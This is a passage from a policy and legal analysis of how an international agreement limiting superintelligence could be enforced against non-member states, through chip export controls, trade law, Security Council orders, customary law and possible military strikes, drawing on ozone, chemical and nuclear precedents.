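AI enforcement most resembles the court's work when the holdout is a great power. Suppose China, Europe and Japan agree to a limit and the United States doesn't. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by around seven months, so the country furthest ahead would be free to continue. Members would have trouble denying it supplies, because American companies design most AI chips and provide much of the software that members' own governments use.

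European states could legally arrest American engineers at their airports if the engineers had broken a member's law on its territory. The United States imposed sanctions on ICC officials over an investigation that had produced no public warrant for an American, so it would probably react severely to the arrest of its leading AI researchers. If China stayed out instead, members would have more control over its chip supply, but China has its own chip industry and could withhold a great deal of trade.

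Scher and colleagues treat both countries as essential. Their draft puts the two on its governing council and relies on their intelligence agencies to check everyone else, so it would need redesigning if either refused to join. Finke expects great powers to comply with an AI agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. That incentive is weaker for a state that never joined, because it has made no promise to break.

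Building trust is the more promising approach in this case, and the holdout can do it without joining the wider treaty. The United States could ban superintelligence by its own law, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, and let China inspect its largest data centres in return for the same access to China's. In the payoff table, each government needs only enough confidence that the other is holding back, and a narrow agreement between the two might provide it. But each would first have to believe that it would be better off if neither built superintelligence than if it alone did.

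## Denying chips and trade to states outside an AI agreement

Members of an AI agreement cannot inspect or prosecute a government that never joined, but they can refuse to sell it what it needs. Denial can work before a forbidden system exists, and it does not require the holdout's consent because members make promises only to each other, about their own exporters and customs. The Dutch government, for example, needs nobody's permission to refuse an export licence for a chipmaking machine built in the Netherlands. The holdout loses a supplier but keeps all its legal rights, including the right to make its own chips.

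Denial is harder to reconcile with the consent rule when governments try to control what happens abroad. An American regulation called the foreign direct product rule requires companies anywhere in the world to get the US government's permission before sending certain buyers goods made with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei, a Chinese technology company, in 2020 because of the rule. Other governments tolerate it partly because they depend on American technology and protection.

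Article I of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues overreaches by allowing only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The article can bind members to withhold such chips from non-members, but it cannot oblige a non-member to switch off chips it already has.

### Trade law

Members of an AI agreement may have made earlier promises to a holdout state that limit their right to deny it chips and trade. Most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members to ban imports from or exports to one another, or to favour one member's goods over another's. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, argue that restrictions on AI products and chips would probably still be lawful.

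WTO law has an exception for measures needed to protect life or health. Judges weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls would qualify if they reduced the danger. WTO law also has a security exception, which lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

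WTO panels have claimed some power to review a government's use of the security exception. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, but only after finding a real emergency between the two countries. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that its steel tariffs were a security matter. The United States ignored those rulings, and since the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, any losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. China filed a complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, and the controls stayed in place.

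An AI agreement would be easier to defend if its members judged outsiders by whether they follow its rules, not by whether they have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, exempts a non-member from its trade bans if the parties agree that it is following the rules. Such an exemption would also help with Taiwan, which makes most AI chips but cannot join most treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

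### What a state would have to do to get chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have members presume approval for AI chip sales to one another and presume refusal for sales to non-members. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. This rule is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can supply a government long after it has left the agreement. Non-members could still rent computing power inside member states, where inspectors could check how they used it.

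The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the market for the specialised memory that AI chips use.

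In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which states would get access to chips by accepting safeguards. An international agency would set standards for overseeing the largest AI projects, and members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that the agency found compliant. A state that was refused could qualify later. Belfield estimates that the restrictions would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and about 0.00026% of all chips.

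Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases. Members would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then hold owners responsible for missing chips and carry out random audits. In the third phase, new chips would have built-in security features. Members would cut off states that refused the safeguards only in the last phase.

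Some of those features would let a seller keep control after delivery. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that report their location, stop working unless an authority regularly renews their permission, and lock themselves if someone tampers with them. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message quickly, since a signal from farther away takes longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions that could withstand a hostile state would take two to five years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a treaty's inspectors and a national regulator need different things from a chip. Washington would be reassured by a lock that only it could open, but few other governments would want to depend on one.

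Trager and colleagues propose that an International AI Organization certify states that regulate their AI developers properly, much as aviation bodies assess national safety regulators. Certified states would stop exporting AI chips to uncertified ones and refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from those states. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major countries could start the scheme and that the trade rules could then encourage the rest to join.

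The most original part of the proposal addresses free-riding. Sanctions tend to be weak because each member would like the others to bear the cost of lost trade. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left, others could follow.

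Import bans would be hard to apply to software and to goods designed with it. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified country's AI helped design a car. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and concluded in 1993 that it was not feasible. The certification plan also covers only civilian AI.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes modeling chip controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate exports of weapons and of goods with military uses. Wassenaar is a weak model for dealing with states that refuse to join, because each member decides for itself what to license and changes need the agreement of every member, including Russia.

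### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU already uses access to its market to regulate foreign AI companies without their governments' consent. Its AI Act covers companies that sell in the EU and foreign systems whose output people use there. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must normally appoint a representative in the EU. If the developer breaks the rules for such models, the European Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw the model.

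Only part of the Act applies so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the ban on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. Enforcement of the rules already in force began on 2 August 2026. Earlier in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It did so partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines.

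In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to buy time. The delay shows how concern about competitiveness can weaken market rules even after they become law.

The Act also does not restrict models kept out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and released it elsewhere. The Act exempts military systems and research done before a product reaches the market. A foreign laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model for its own government without breaking EU law.

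### How the ozone treaty spread

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for denying trade to states outside an agreement. It targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Its members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. In 1993 they also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products containing CFCs from them. Forty-six countries signed the treaty in 1987, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

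It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade measures. A government deciding whether to join compares two costs:

join if the cost of following the rules < the cost of being shut out

The trade bans made staying outside the treaty more expensive. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and had begun making CFCs, is often cited as a country that joined because of the bans, in 1992. But complying was also getting cheaper. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs and switch to substitutes, and some electronics firms saved money by cleaning circuit boards without them.

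China and India also received money to switch away from CFCs. The trade bans threatened them less because both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs of switching. Poorer countries also received an extra ten years to comply.

A later amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, provides a partial test. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Bans on trade with states that reject the amendment begin only in 2033, yet 175 parties, about 88% of the total, have already accepted it. Their early acceptance suggests that affordable substitutes and financial help mattered a great deal. The threat of bans may still have influenced them, since companies plan years ahead.

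No cheap substitute would give a government the military advantage it hopes to get from superintelligence, so the ozone precedent is a fair guide only to states that would accept supervised access to existing AI.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bars its members from transferring the most dangerous chemicals to non-members. Since 2000 the ban has also covered a second group, which includes ingredients for nerve agents and mustard gas. Members may transfer a third group, made in large amounts for ordinary industry, to non-members only if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use. If Anyone Builds It, the website that hosts Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, lists 193 parties to the convention. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside.

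The prospect of lost trade helped persuade at least one great power to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical companies told the Senate that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. But those companies had no wish to make nerve gas, so they gave up little when the United States joined.

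Trade restrictions had less effect on governments that wanted chemical weapons. Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention and built up a stockpile. It joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening airstrikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. International investigators later found that Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons after the country joined.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may supply nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under international inspection. The treaty has 191 parties, and inspections have become normal for most of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them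 today. Alliances also helped limit the spread, since countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection.

Four states acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty's limits:

| State | Position | How it got around denial |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Bought a reactor from France in the 1950s, before the treaty existed |
| India | Never joined | Used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes; first test in 1974 |
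| Pakistan | Never joined | Used centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands, parts bought in Europe and help from China; tests in 1998 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its exit in 2003 | Built its reactor and extracted plutonium while still a member; first test in 2006 |

Supplier governments tightened their export rules after India's test. The new rules slowed Pakistan, which needed more than a decade to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but did not stop it. The suppliers' unity also weakened in 2008, when they exempted India from the requirement to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection because the United States, which wanted India as a partner, asked them to. Pakistan had already undermined efforts to keep the technology from other states. From the late 1980s until about 2003, the network run by its leading centrifuge scientist, A. Q. Khan, sold centrifuge technology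 to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has tried to deny AI chips to China since October 2022. Its policy has changed often:

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred exports to China of the best AI chips and much chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the slightly weaker A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers |
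| October 2023 | Barred those chips too, and required licences for more than 40 other countries | Nvidia designed the H20, weaker again |
| December 2024 | Restricted the memory that AI chips need | Chinese firms had already built up stocks |
| January 2025 | Announced limits on chip sales to most of the world | A new administration dropped them in May, just before companies had to comply |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Agreed to allow sales that summer in return for 15% of the revenue |
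| December 2025 | Agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, far stronger than the H20, for a 25% share | Beijing had been urging companies to buy Chinese chips |

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year ending in January 2025, 13% of its revenue, so it had strong reasons to lobby for sales. The last two rows of the table show a government taking a share of the income from exports it had restricted on security grounds. Any coalition that denied chips to a rich state outside the agreement would also be tempted to allow sales in return for a share of the income.

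Chip smuggling has been substantial. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Belfield's paper, written in 2024, had reported that most assessments considered the diversion of chips small. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Chinese companies have also legally rented chips in data centres abroad.

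China's own production of AI chips has grown from a low base. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, and most of them are faster than Huawei's.

The controls have worked best on EUV machines. The Dutch government has withheld an export licence since 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. Huawei's Chinese supplier has had to print its chips with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If they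 are right, the controls will have delayed China's first EUV-made chips by about a decade.

Denying chips has delayed China much less in AI itself. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models trail the American ones by around seven months on Finke's estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its models on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the first limit. The controls did hurt DeepSeek, whose founder said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money. No one knows how large the gap would be without the controls, but China did not need equal hardware to stay close.

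### Copying, and China's own controls

One way to catch up without equal hardware is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

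Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, because the copier needs only access to the stronger model. Scher and colleagues mention that members could bar outsiders from using their models online, but anyone with an intermediary in a member state could get around the ban. Distillation would be less dangerous if the agreement had stopped members from building stronger models. A holdout could use it to match the members' best model, but would have to do its own research to go further.

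China is also preparing to restrict other states' access to its AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps, and exempts technology already made public. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. In the meantime, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

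The draft means that both leading AI powers now have, or are building, the licensing offices that an agreement would need. It also means that a coalition that cut off China could expect China to cut it off in return. China refines most of the rare-earth metals used in motors and electronics, and it has already used them to retaliate. After it tightened exports in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop work. That November, the US and China each suspended some of their newest restrictions for a year.

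### Which holdouts denial could stop, and for how long

A state with few chips and no chip industry is the easiest to stop, if every producer takes part. Some chips would still be smuggled in. A thousand chips could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three weeks, and smugglers appear to have moved many times that number into China in a single year. A project at today's largest scale would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, plus a steady supply of replacements, which would be much harder for a small state to hide.

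Denial would come too late for a state that had already bought its chips. At the 2025 prices in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million. Running at half speed, they would take less than four months to perform 10²⁶ operations, about five times Belfield's figure for training OpenAI's GPT-4.

Belfield argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because better ones soon replace them. That is true while everyone is racing, but under a halt, a holdout's chips would have no newer ones to compete with and would remain useful until they wore out. Members would therefore need to restrict sales before the agreement took effect, when the state concerned had not yet refused to join.

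Better methods also erode denial. Scher and colleagues' figure, that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, gives a rough estimate of how long it lasts:

years gained = log(members' computing power ÷ holdout's computing power) ÷ log 3

If members held the holdout to a tenth of their computing power, they would have a lead of about two years, and at a hundredth, about four. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked and China about 15%. That five-to-one ratio implies an American lead of about a year and a half. The actual lead is shorter, probably because Chinese companies concentrate their chips on fewer projects and learn from published research and distillation. A ban on research would make denial effective for longer, but only if the holdout's researchers could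 not make the same advances themselves.

Denying chips to states outside an agreement largely fails if a chip-producing power stays out, because that power can supply itself and sell to other holdouts, as A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuges. Huawei has already looked for buyers for its AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. By contrast, most of the world's CFC producers were inside the Montreal Protocol from the start, so the few states that refused to join had nowhere else to buy.

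If China stayed outside the agreement, members could probably slow its chipmaking for years by withholding EUV machines, though they would lose Chinese goods. If the United States stayed outside, they could not do the same. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control production steps that American companies cannot yet replace, so in principle they could cut off the United States. But ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from its own factory in San Diego, and all four governments rely on American forces for their defence.

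## Security Council orders, customary law and the use of force

Denying chips to a state outside an AI agreement achieves little if that state can make its own. Members of the agreement could still ask the UN Security Council to order the state to stop its AI project, argue that general international law already restricts the project, or disable it by force.

### Laws made by the Security Council

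UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives this obligation priority over their other treaties. Chapter VII lets the Council order sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to peace. The Council also used Chapter VII to refer Darfur and Libya to the ICC. A Chapter VII order would bind even a state that had refused to join an AI agreement.

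The Council usually deals with one crisis at a time, but it has occasionally written general rules for all states. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then. The Council had imposed much of a treaty on more than 180 governments that had not joined it, which is close to what members of an AI agreement would want.

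Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the A. Q. Khan network. It required states to outlaw the making or acquiring of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by anyone not acting for a state, and to control exports of related materials. It did not restrict governments' own arsenals and, by its terms, did not change any state's rights or duties under the existing weapons treaties. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council, voted in favour but objected that 15 states should not legislate for the rest.

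An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would suit a case in which a small state rents land to a foreign company. The Council could order every government to stop private developers on its territory from training models above a set limit. To stop a government from building such a model itself, the Council would have to go further than it did for nuclear weapons. Compliance would probably be uneven. Nearly every state has reported to the committee that oversees Resolution 1540, but many still lack some of the required laws, and the committee cannot punish them.

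### The veto

A Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and no vote against from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so any of the five could block an order against itself. The Council could impose AI limits on all states only if all five voted for them or abstained, which means it could not bind the most dangerous potential holdouts while they still objected.

The veto also protects weaker states that have the support of a permanent member. The Council tightened sanctions on North Korea after each of its six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over its missile launches, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. By then North Korea was supplying Russia with shells for its war in Ukraine. A state that stayed outside international AI rules could expect similar help if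 it mattered to one of the five permanent members.

Negotiators found a partial way around the veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under Resolution 2231, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China called their return invalid and refused to recognise it. An AI resolution could make sanctions automatic in the same way, but all five permanent members would have to let it pass, and any that later changed its mind could ignore the sanctions.

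### How custom forms

Customary law binds states even if they never voted for it or signed it, but a common practice becomes customary law only if states believe the law requires it. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is not customary law because no state believes it is legally required.

The ICJ held in 1969 that a customary rule requires extensive and nearly uniform state practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For advanced AI, those are above all the United States and China. A hundred countries that lack the ability to build superintelligence could hardly create a customary ban on it by not building it.

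A state can also escape a new rule of customary law by objecting openly and consistently while the rule is forming. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. The exception does not cover the few rules that no state may opt out of, such as the ban on genocide. When 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, the United States, Britain and France immediately declared that they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. A government that refused to sign an AI treaty could issue a similar statement just as quickly.

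### Harm across borders and the climate opinion

Members might do better to rely on an existing customary rule. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the American state of Washington. The arbitrators ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another. The ICJ later developed this into a duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders. The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must make every reasonable effort to prevent the harm but does not guarantee the result.

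The ICJ applied this duty to greenhouse gases in its advisory opinion of July 2025. Under the opinion, states must do more to prevent harm as it becomes more likely or more serious. They must regulate private companies as well as their own conduct, and may not delay because the science is uncertain. They must also cooperate in good faith, though they need not sign any particular treaty.

The judges said that customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* notes that custom would bind the United States even after it had left the Paris Agreement. A non-member that cooperates with the members in an equivalent way may be able to show that it is meeting its customary duties. One that does not cooperate carries "the full burden of demonstrating" that its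 policies comply.

This is a significant way to reach a holdout without breaking the consent rule. The treaty still does not bind the non-member, but judges can assess the non-member against the conduct of the treaty's members. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* reports that all 15 judges supported the opinion, although it is not legally binding.

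### A duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the precautionary principle, states may not put off preventive measures merely because the evidence of a grave and irreversible harm is incomplete.
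2. This is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment.
3. Human rights law requires states to protect life actively, including from threats that are uncertain.
4. Experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development to reduce that risk.

The second premise is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires. In the climate opinion, the ICJ gave precaution a smaller role, as a guide to how much effort the duty to prevent environmental harm requires. Extending that duty to AI would mean arguing by analogy, perhaps from the ICJ's broader statement in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

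The evidence is also weaker than it is for climate change. The ICJ could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments themselves approve, and it called the required effort "stringent" because those reports are so clear. There is no comparable agreement about AI, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. This objection does not defeat their argument, because the ICJ also said that a state would fail in its duty if it disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks". With weaker evidence, though, a court would probably demand less of governments.

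Even if the whole argument succeeds, it gives states a duty to regulate, which is much weaker than a duty to stop. A government racing to build superintelligence could set up a licensing office, require safety tests and claim to have met its obligations. It could also claim that building it before a reckless rival did was the cautious choice.

The human rights premise does not fully hold for the states that matter most. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty protecting the right to life. The United States has ratified it but denies that the treaty gives it duties to people abroad.

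A coalition would also find it hard to take a holdout to court. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that generally accepts the ICJ's authority to hear cases against it. The UN General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without a holdout's agreement, but the one it requested on climate change took more than two years.

Custom would still be useful to members because a breach of it can justify countermeasures. These are proportionate acts by an injured state that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement, and they may not involve force. If a holdout's project breached a customary duty, members with trade commitments to that state would have a better legal excuse for breaking them.

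### The draft treaty's protective actions

Article XII of the draft treaty published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes much further. It would authorise any member to take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that the state was trying to develop superintelligence or was about to. These could include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues include a nearly identical article in their draft.

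The drafters set several limits on the use of force. Except in an emergency, a member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, reduce harm to civilians where practical and end once the threat is gone. The attacker must publicly explain the purpose of the attack and the conditions for stopping it, and may not use it to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

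According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), no member would have to enforce the ban against outsiders, but each would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to do so. Under the website's draft, a state that leaves the treaty would have 12 months to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and would remain subject to protective actions afterwards.

Some of these limits are weaker than they look. The website's draft treats any unauthorised work above its low thresholds as a bid for superintelligence, so a fairly modest project could meet the test for an attack. An Executive Council reviews an attack only after it has happened. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so it could not censure either country without that country's agreement.

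Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, stops short of force, suggesting export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation if a state outside the treaty tries to build superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that saving humanity would justify limited military action, and even war if the holdout chose to escalate, though it expects that a clear warning would usually make an attack unnecessary.

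### Whether self-defence covers a strike

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The two main exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Members of an AI treaty cannot create a further exception by agreeing among themselves, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. If they agreed not to treat a strike on a non-member as aggression, that agreement would not bind the non-member.

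The drafters therefore rely on self-defence, which they say may require pre-emptive action because AI threats could develop quickly. Many lawyers accept that a state need not wait until it is attacked. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", leaving no other means and no time to deliberate.

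A strike on a data centre during a training run would be hard to justify under this test. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* says that a possible attack at an unknown future date falls far short of it, and that dropping the requirement of imminence would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. An article in JUSTICE, an Israeli-based legal journal, defends Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran as lawful anticipation of an attack, but even that argument depends on a hostile state that was expected to attack.

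An AI project might involve no planned attack. If its makers lost control of a system meant for peaceful use, the disaster would be more like a reactor accident than an invasion. The best argument for using force anyway is that the last chance to act might come before the system existed, because nobody could defend themselves afterwards. Some American officials have used a similar "last window" argument to justify strikes on terrorists. The argument might cover a project on the verge of success, but not every training run above a cautious limit, and nobody knows how to tell when a project is that close.

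If the argument is valid, any government that sincerely feared American AI laboratories could claim a right to bomb them today.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes without clear authority, but not that they have a right to do so. The nuclear treaty gives no state the authority to attack another for breaking it, according to JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025).

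### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce plutonium for bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of it until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

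Israel's bombing of a reactor in Syria in September 2007 had a more lasting effect. Syria had built the reactor with North Korean help, and there is no sign that it built another. Iraq had its own scientists and oil money, while Syria depended on a foreign supplier. Similarly, a holdout state that could not replace its AI chips might take much longer to recover from a strike than one that could.

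Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board adopted a resolution on Iran's failure to account for its nuclear material. American aircraft joined the attacks nine days later. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's programme by a few months, though the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, though not only over its nuclear programme.

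Yudkowsky and Soares's website cites the June 2025 American strike on Iran's nuclear sites as a case where this method "has worked before". The evidence that it worked is thin. The strikes damaged buildings and machines but made the remaining nuclear material harder to track, and they may have encouraged other governments to seek nuclear weapons. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran’s nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* argues that many will conclude that a bomb might guarantee security and that following the rules does not.

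A large data centre would be an easier target than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain. Data centres stand above ground and need a lot of electricity and cooling. But a finished AI model is a file, and its owners can copy it to another country before a strike. An attack would therefore have to come before training finished, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

### Deterrence by sabotage

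Rival states might also threaten each other's projects without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. Its rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected sabotage might not start.

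Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. The resulting threats would range from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical strikes, though they argue that stabilising measures could make these threats safer. Deterrence of this kind requires no one's consent, so it could apply to a great power outside an AI agreement.

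The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a government knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but may not know that a rival's next training run will be the decisive one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the arrangement would be stable only if states could monitor each other's projects and reliably disrupt them. The size of today's data centres probably makes both possible, but better algorithms could change that. Laboratories would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough to let rival governments in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high.

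### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear sites. Governments have been much more cautious about attacking states that had nuclear weapons or were close to getting them. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about cooperating, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb the next year. In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

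Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks a holdout's AI project has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that a strike would halve that chance by delaying the work. If the holdout has no nuclear weapons and the strike carries a 1% risk of an equally terrible war, the total risk would fall to about 6%, so a strike would make sense on these terms. If the holdout is nuclear-armed and the strike carries an 8% risk of nuclear war, the total would rise to about 13%, and the government would be safer doing nothing.

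A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 90% would prefer to strike in both cases, because even the riskier strike would reduce that chance to about 53%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is at least that high, which explains much of their willingness to use force. The holdout's leaders would also have to believe that their rivals saw the danger that way. If they thought the rivals' estimate was nearer 10%, they could reasonably mistake a serious threat to bomb their data centres for a bluff, and both sides might discover the mistake too late.
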